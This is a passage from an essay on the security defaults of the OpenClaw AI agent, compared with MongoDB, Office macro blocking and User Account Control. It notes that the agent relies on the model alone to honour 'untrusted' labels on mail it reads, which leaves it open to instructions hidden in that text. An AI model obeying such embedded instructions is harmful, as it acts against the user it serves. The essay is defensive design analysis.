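Some of an agent's defaults closely resemble those of older software. Few people need strangers to reach their gateway, so OpenClaw could require logins for network installations without taking much from its users, just as MongoDB could limit its default to local access. The same may be true of shell commands for households. Someone who wants her receipts found and her messages answered doesn't need a shell, provided the agent has a proper tool for searching mail. Turning the shell off by default would inconvenience her about as little as the macro block inconvenienced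 most readers of Word documents.

Office could block macros from the internet because it can distinguish the program in a file from the text, so it can show the text without running the program. A language model has no such separation between program and text when it reads her messages. OpenClaw's "untrusted" labels resemble the Mark of the Web, but Office enforces that mark, whereas OpenClaw relies on the model alone to act on its labels.

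IBM's observation about links and PDFs applies well to the agent. Incoming mail and outgoing replies are like links in that a vendor can't block either for most users without removing the function they installed the agent for.

User Account Control is probably the closest precedent for an agent's broad access to files and commands. It suggests that making ordinary rights the default will annoy people for a year or two, and that the annoyance will ease largely because developers rewrite their software to need fewer rights. Skill authors could do the same if OpenClaw ran skills in a sandbox by default, but they have little reason to while every skill gets full access.
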